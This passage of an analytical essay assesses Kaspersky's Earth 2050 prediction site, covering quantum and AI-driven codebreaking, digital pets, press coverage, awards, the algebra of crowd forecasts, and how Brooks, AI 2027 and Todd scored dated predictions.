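Malanov predicted that by 2050 security services or master criminals would use quantum computers to break encryption. He explained that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from the product is very hard. In one widely used kind of encryption, anyone can lock a message using the product, but only someone who knows the original numbers can unlock it. A large enough quantum computer could find those numbers quickly.

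Malanov called the result a "cryptocalypse", in which a thief with a stolen bank card would immediately know its PIN and a criminal could alter a cash machine's message so that a withdrawal of $1,000 looked like $10. His phrase "universal decryption" is an overstatement. Quantum computers threaten the kind of encryption he described, but the best quantum attacks known against many other ciphers are much weaker, and longer keys can offset them.

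In May 2026, quantum computers were still too small and error-prone to break widely used encryption, according to *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026). But some specialists expect that to change much sooner than Malanov did. *Go maintainer joins collective klaxon about encryption-breaking quantum computers*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a warning that machines able to break it might be only about three years away.

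Malanov wanted new safety standards "fast", and the United States now has some. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on this kind of cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than expected.

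A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The attack needs a quantum computer and does not concern the multiplication problem that Malanov described, so it is not his cryptocalypse, though it is relevant to the systems meant to prevent one.

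Malanov did not mention AI as a codebreaker, which may be the prediction's biggest omission. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that a Claude model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The model needed 60 hours to find the weakness in a scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, The Record (December 2026) reported that there are also unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from the lattice results. US officials urged a faster switch to new systems but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

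### Digital pets and home robots

Kaspersky's *Families adopting digital pets and home robots*, one of the most recent entries on the site, predicts that by 2050 most families with children will have a digital pet that helps with homework, gives emotional support and teaches life skills. Digital pets would be far more popular than animals and would have rights protected by law. Home robots would do chores, tutor children and give advice about school and relationships. Kaspersky attached the prediction to Madrid, although nothing in it is specific to the city.

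The idea of rights for machines had appeared on the site before, in Ian Pearson's picture of protesting robots. The expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future thought some people would demand such rights because robots would pretend to have emotions, and hoped for laws to forbid this. Kaspersky presented legal rights as part of a pleasant future and did not discuss whether a digital pet could feel anything.

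As evidence, the company cited a November 2025 survey of 3,000 people in 15 countries by its own market research centre. Of these, 43% believed that home robots would become family members, and 31% were sure that children would adopt digital pets instead of real ones. The company's next sentence advises readers to prepare by setting up Smart Home Monitoring in Kaspersky Premium, one of its paid products.

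The survey is weak evidence about 2050. It measures what people believed in 2025, and most of them have no special knowledge of how robots will develop or what they will cost. The 43% is a share of respondents, not the probability that the event will happen. Even if the survey were strong evidence, it wouldn't support the prediction's confident tone, since more than two-thirds of respondents did not say they were sure about digital pets.

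The wording is also a problem. People already call their dogs family members, and some might say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner, so the 43% could include people with very different expectations. Kaspersky did not explain how it chose the respondents. If it chose them at random, the sampling error would be less than two percentage points, but the survey would still measure only opinion. The 15 countries did not include Japan, where the Tamagotchi, a popular electronic pet, originated in the 1990s.

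In a May 2026 comment about the Tamagotchi, a visitor asked whether Kaspersky meant only that such toys would become more common and realistic. A toy that sells well for a few years is very different from a pet that replaces dogs. Sales figures and the number of families still using a home robot a year after buying it would be better evidence than another survey.

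## How the project was received and whether its predictions can be tested

Journalists mostly treated Earth 2050 as entertainment. POSSIBLE Moscow, the agency that built the site, said in its award entry on Love the Work that 85 publications had covered the project. Several well-known outlets did little more than retell the predictions and describe the pictures.

### Press coverage

New Atlas published the closest thing to a review. Its writer sorted the predictions into good, bad and weird. One contributor expected forests to return almost to their pre-industrial extent because people would have given up paper. The writer asked whether people would also have stopped clearing forest for cattle, a good objection because farming destroys far more forest than papermaking. Another contributor thought constant surveillance would create a demand for "antisocial spaces" in Amsterdam, where people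 could get drunk and drop litter. The writer joked that people can already do this, but the contributor meant that they could do it without being recorded.

New Atlas called the ideas "pie-in-the-sky thinking" and the site a time capsule that would let people in 2050 see "just how far wrong we got it". The writer judged the predictions' accuracy but didn't estimate how likely any of them was.

The Verge sorted a few of the predictions by plausibility in *What the Earth will look like in 2050*. It described buildings that people never need to leave as believable, hologram teachers as ambitious, and toilets that analyse their contents as strange. It gave no reasons, and a strange prediction isn't necessarily unlikely. For example, a toilet that runs medical tests needs much less new technology than a hologram that can appear anywhere.

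The Verge credited WIRED with the story and with the observation that Barcelona and Shanghai looked sleek while Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, was entirely underwater. *The World in 30 Years* (Bhavsar, 2017) instead described the Dhaka prediction as a sea-level rise of a few dozen centimetres, with people having abandoned the flooded coast. Neither The Verge nor WIRED pointed out that much of Dhaka stands several metres above sea level, so a rise of that size would not submerge the whole city.

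Bhavsar, an editor at the technology site Futurism, otherwise repeated the predictions with almost no assessment. He wrote that New York might be "the futuristic paradise that we've all been waiting for". The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, then republished his article as *What will 2050 look like?*, so the predictions reached a policy audience unchecked.

ShortList's *We know what Earth might look like by 2050* (2017) jokingly described the project's city pictures, with jetpacks for the Shanghai police and miniature pandas as pets in Washington. The writer suggested that the makers of *I, Robot*, a 2004 film set in 2035, might have been right about the future, and cited Kaspersky's site as support, although the site's predictions are also imagined and so aren't evidence for the film's.

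The Moscow Times retold the Moscow predictions, including domes where residents could ski in summer. Information Age repeated the company's claim that every forecast could come true within a couple of decades. None of these six outlets quoted an independent expert on whether any prediction was likely.

### Prizes and audience figures

Designers were more enthusiastic about the site. In November 2017 Kaspersky announced that it had won a Best of the Best award from Red Dot, an international design competition. It also won the Grand Prix, the competition's highest single award, which went to five projects that year. According to Red Dot, the jury found the site "beautifully done with smooth animations" and liked that visitors could comment on how probable the predictions were.

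The project also won advertising prizes. AdsSpot's *Kaspersky Lab Digital Earth 2050* (2017) lists a gold for the website and a silver for "branded content" at the Red Apple festival. The site was later nominated in the community category of the 2021 Index Award, a design prize. The Index Project's page describes the site in Kaspersky's own words.

OODA Loop classified the site as speculative design. That label suits it better than any comparison with forecasting, because a speculative design can succeed even if what it shows never exists. OODA Loop published its article during the COP27 climate conference and dedicated it to the future of the planet. The article quoted the design editor Giorgia Lombardo, who had put Earth 2050 on a 2020 list of eight speculative designs and called such projects "food for our dreams".

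By definition, speculative designs are not supposed to be commercial proposals, but POSSIBLE Moscow's award entry offered companies the chance to create "branded predictions". Samsung, for example, wrote one about smart lenses that would replace today's gadgets. As an electronics company, it has an interest in persuading people that they will need new electronics.

Kaspersky counted a million page views in the first nine months, or about 3,700 a day. The agency claimed 122,000 shares on social media. In 2019 Eugene Kaspersky said 71% of visitors were aged 18 to 35 and that they came from nine countries he named and "another 200". His count must have included territories, since the United Nations has only 193 members. He took the young audience as a sign that humanity's future would turn out well.

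The prizes and audience figures don't measure the accuracy of the predictions. A jury can judge an animation without knowing whether a claim about 2050 will come true, and a page view is counted whether or not the reader believes the prediction. The figures also don't measure whether the project met the agency's stated objective of making people look more closely at the security of future technologies. To measure that, Kaspersky would have had to ask visitors about their habits before and after they used the site.

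### When a crowd is more accurate than its members

In the same 2019 post, Eugene Kaspersky claimed that many partly accurate predictions "add up to a lot more accuracy". This is true under certain conditions, which can be derived with a little algebra.

Suppose several people guess the year of the same event, and the crowd's guess is the average of theirs. Then, whatever the numbers,

*crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses*

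The squared error is the distance between a guess and the truth, multiplied by itself. The variance measures how widely the guesses are spread. It is the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's guess.

Take three people who guess 2030, 2040 and 2060 for an event that happens in 2040. Their average is 2043.3.

| Guess | Error in years | Squared error | Squared distance from 2043.3 |
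|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −10 | 100 | 177.8 |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 2060 | +20 | 400 | 277.8 |
| Average | | 166.7 | 155.6 |

The crowd's squared error is 166.7 − 155.6 = 11.1, so the crowd misses by about 3.3 years, while the three individuals miss by ten years on average. Because variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't be larger than the individuals' average squared error. The crowd can still do worse than its best member, who was exactly right here, but usually nobody knows in advance who that will be.

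Averaging works here because one person guessed too early and another too late, so their errors offset each other. It can't remove an error that everybody shares. If the three had guessed 2050, 2060 and 2070, their average would be 2060, which is 20 years out, and the squared error would be 466.7 − 66.7 = 400.

Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus on the same questions. A score of zero would have meant a tie. A team of the ten best programs came close, at −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The weaker programs evidently added more error than useful variety. An organiser can leave out weaker forecasters only after scoring everyone's forecasts, and nobody has scored the contributors to Earth 2050.

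### Why the algebra does not apply to Earth 2050

The contributors to Earth 2050 were not answering the same question, so their predictions can't be combined into a crowd guess or used to calculate a variance. Even predictions on the same subject are rarely about the same outcome. For driverless cars, Thomas Frey's date is 2030 and the date for Moscow is 2040. Their average, 2035, has no clear meaning because Frey's prediction is about replacing drivers in general, while the other is about most of the traffic in one city.

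The differences were also partly deliberate. In the FAQ that OODA Loop reprinted, the site's editors explained that equipment looks different from place to place in 2050 because the future is "a motley mosaic of many concepts and ideas". Variety suits an anthology, since a reader learns more from varied stories than from 400 versions of one. But it also makes the spread of ideas an editorial choice, so there is no reason to expect the errors in them to cancel out.

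The share of votes in favour of a prediction is not a probability, because visitors can click to agree or disagree but can't say how likely they think the prediction is. Suppose 100 visitors each give a prediction a 60% chance. All of them may click to agree, and the site will show unanimous support even though each visitor sees a 40% chance of failure. If they each gave it a 40% chance instead, all 100 might disagree, so a small change in opinion could move the result from one extreme to the other.

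Many predictions also contain several claims. A visitor who believes in Brin's phosphate shortage but not in his asteroid base has only one vote for the whole story. Nobody can tell from the votes which visitors have good judgement until the dates of some predictions have passed.

Kaspersky could have tested the claim about crowds by asking every visitor in which year driverless cars will make half of all car journeys in Moscow, then publishing the average and the spread. The algebra would apply to numerical answers like these.

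### What the company admitted

Kaspersky's staff sometimes made more modest claims. Eugene Kaspersky wrote in the same post that the future is difficult to predict. Vladislav Biryukov compared long-range prediction to forecasting the weather a year ahead. He described the site as a way to make people think about the future and what they could do now to improve it.

A false prediction can be a success by that standard. If a reader of Vitaly Kamluk's story about hacked household robots buys a safer robot, the story has done some good even if the attacks never happen. Brin and Kamluk never promised probabilities, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not giving any. The criticism does apply to Kaspersky's further claims that the collection becomes more accurate as it grows and that ratings help people see which predictions are more realistic.

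Biryukov's comparison with the weather also allows that distant predictions can be useful, if forecasters keep them general enough and are honest about the odds. Nobody can say a year ahead whether it will rain in Moscow on a particular day in July. But a forecaster can say that July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and can use old records to estimate the chance of rain.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

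On 1 January 2018, ten months after Kaspersky launched Earth 2050, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight up to 1 January 2050. His method was very different from Kaspersky's. He attached explicit dates to his predictions so that people could "hold me to whether I turn out to be right or wrong".

As Brooks (2019) explained in his first annual review, each of his predictions has one or more of three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. He marks a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

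In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth annual review, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had also almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. Earth 2050's contributors had no comparable reason to leave things out, because nobody was going to score their predictions.

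By July 2026, 19 of Brooks's 2018 predictions were still open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he shortened his tables and promised to continue the annual reviews. One open prediction is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Kaspersky expects digital pets to be far more popular than animals by 2050. These predictions could both be right only if families switched to digital pets very quickly or preferred one that seemed less intelligent, attentive or faithful than a dog.

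Brooks's method has weaknesses too. He gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell which predictions he was nearly certain of. His "no earlier than" predictions also count as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks now thinks his predictions about people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. In 2019 he suggested partly fixing this by coloring such predictions light blue if the event still hadn't happened years later.

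He also judges his own predictions, and some of his verdicts depend on how he defines terms. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He defined "driverless" as operating without human help, even remote help, but Waymo's staff can send instructions to its cars. In July 2026 he relaxed the definition to include Waymo and still called the prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo was aiming for only ten major cities that year.

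Readers can dispute such decisions and catch errors because the older versions are still online. For example, the 2019 table gives "no earlier than 2022" for the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, while the shortened table of July 2026 gives 2021, which is probably a copying error.

### Scoring a story

Futurologists can present their predictions as stories and still have them tested. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how AI might develop over the following years and includes many figures that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for its first year with what happened.

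The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion, slightly below OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. Overall, the measurable parts of the story were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to 75%.

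Brin's phosphate story also contains many numbers, but its first date is 2030. Earth 2050 could have included milestones for 2018 or 2020, so that readers could tell early whether a story was coming true.

### What scoring found about AI forecasts

Scoring can also show whether forecasters tend to miss in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

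The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median prediction, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Although many specialists answered the same question, their median was badly wrong because most of them erred in the same direction.

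Todd's results are compatible with those of Brooks, who found that he had been too optimistic. Brooks mostly predicted cars, robots and rockets, which companies have to build and operate safely in the physical world, while Todd mostly looked at software and the money it earns. Todd's record also covers only 18 months, and many of his questions measured the same underlying progress, so one surprise could make several forecasts wrong at once.

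Todd's own errors were large. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. Because he had written the number down, he could work out what had gone wrong. He had assumed that AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to the older, slower trend. He had also treated a rise in benchmark scores from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are a doubling. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.
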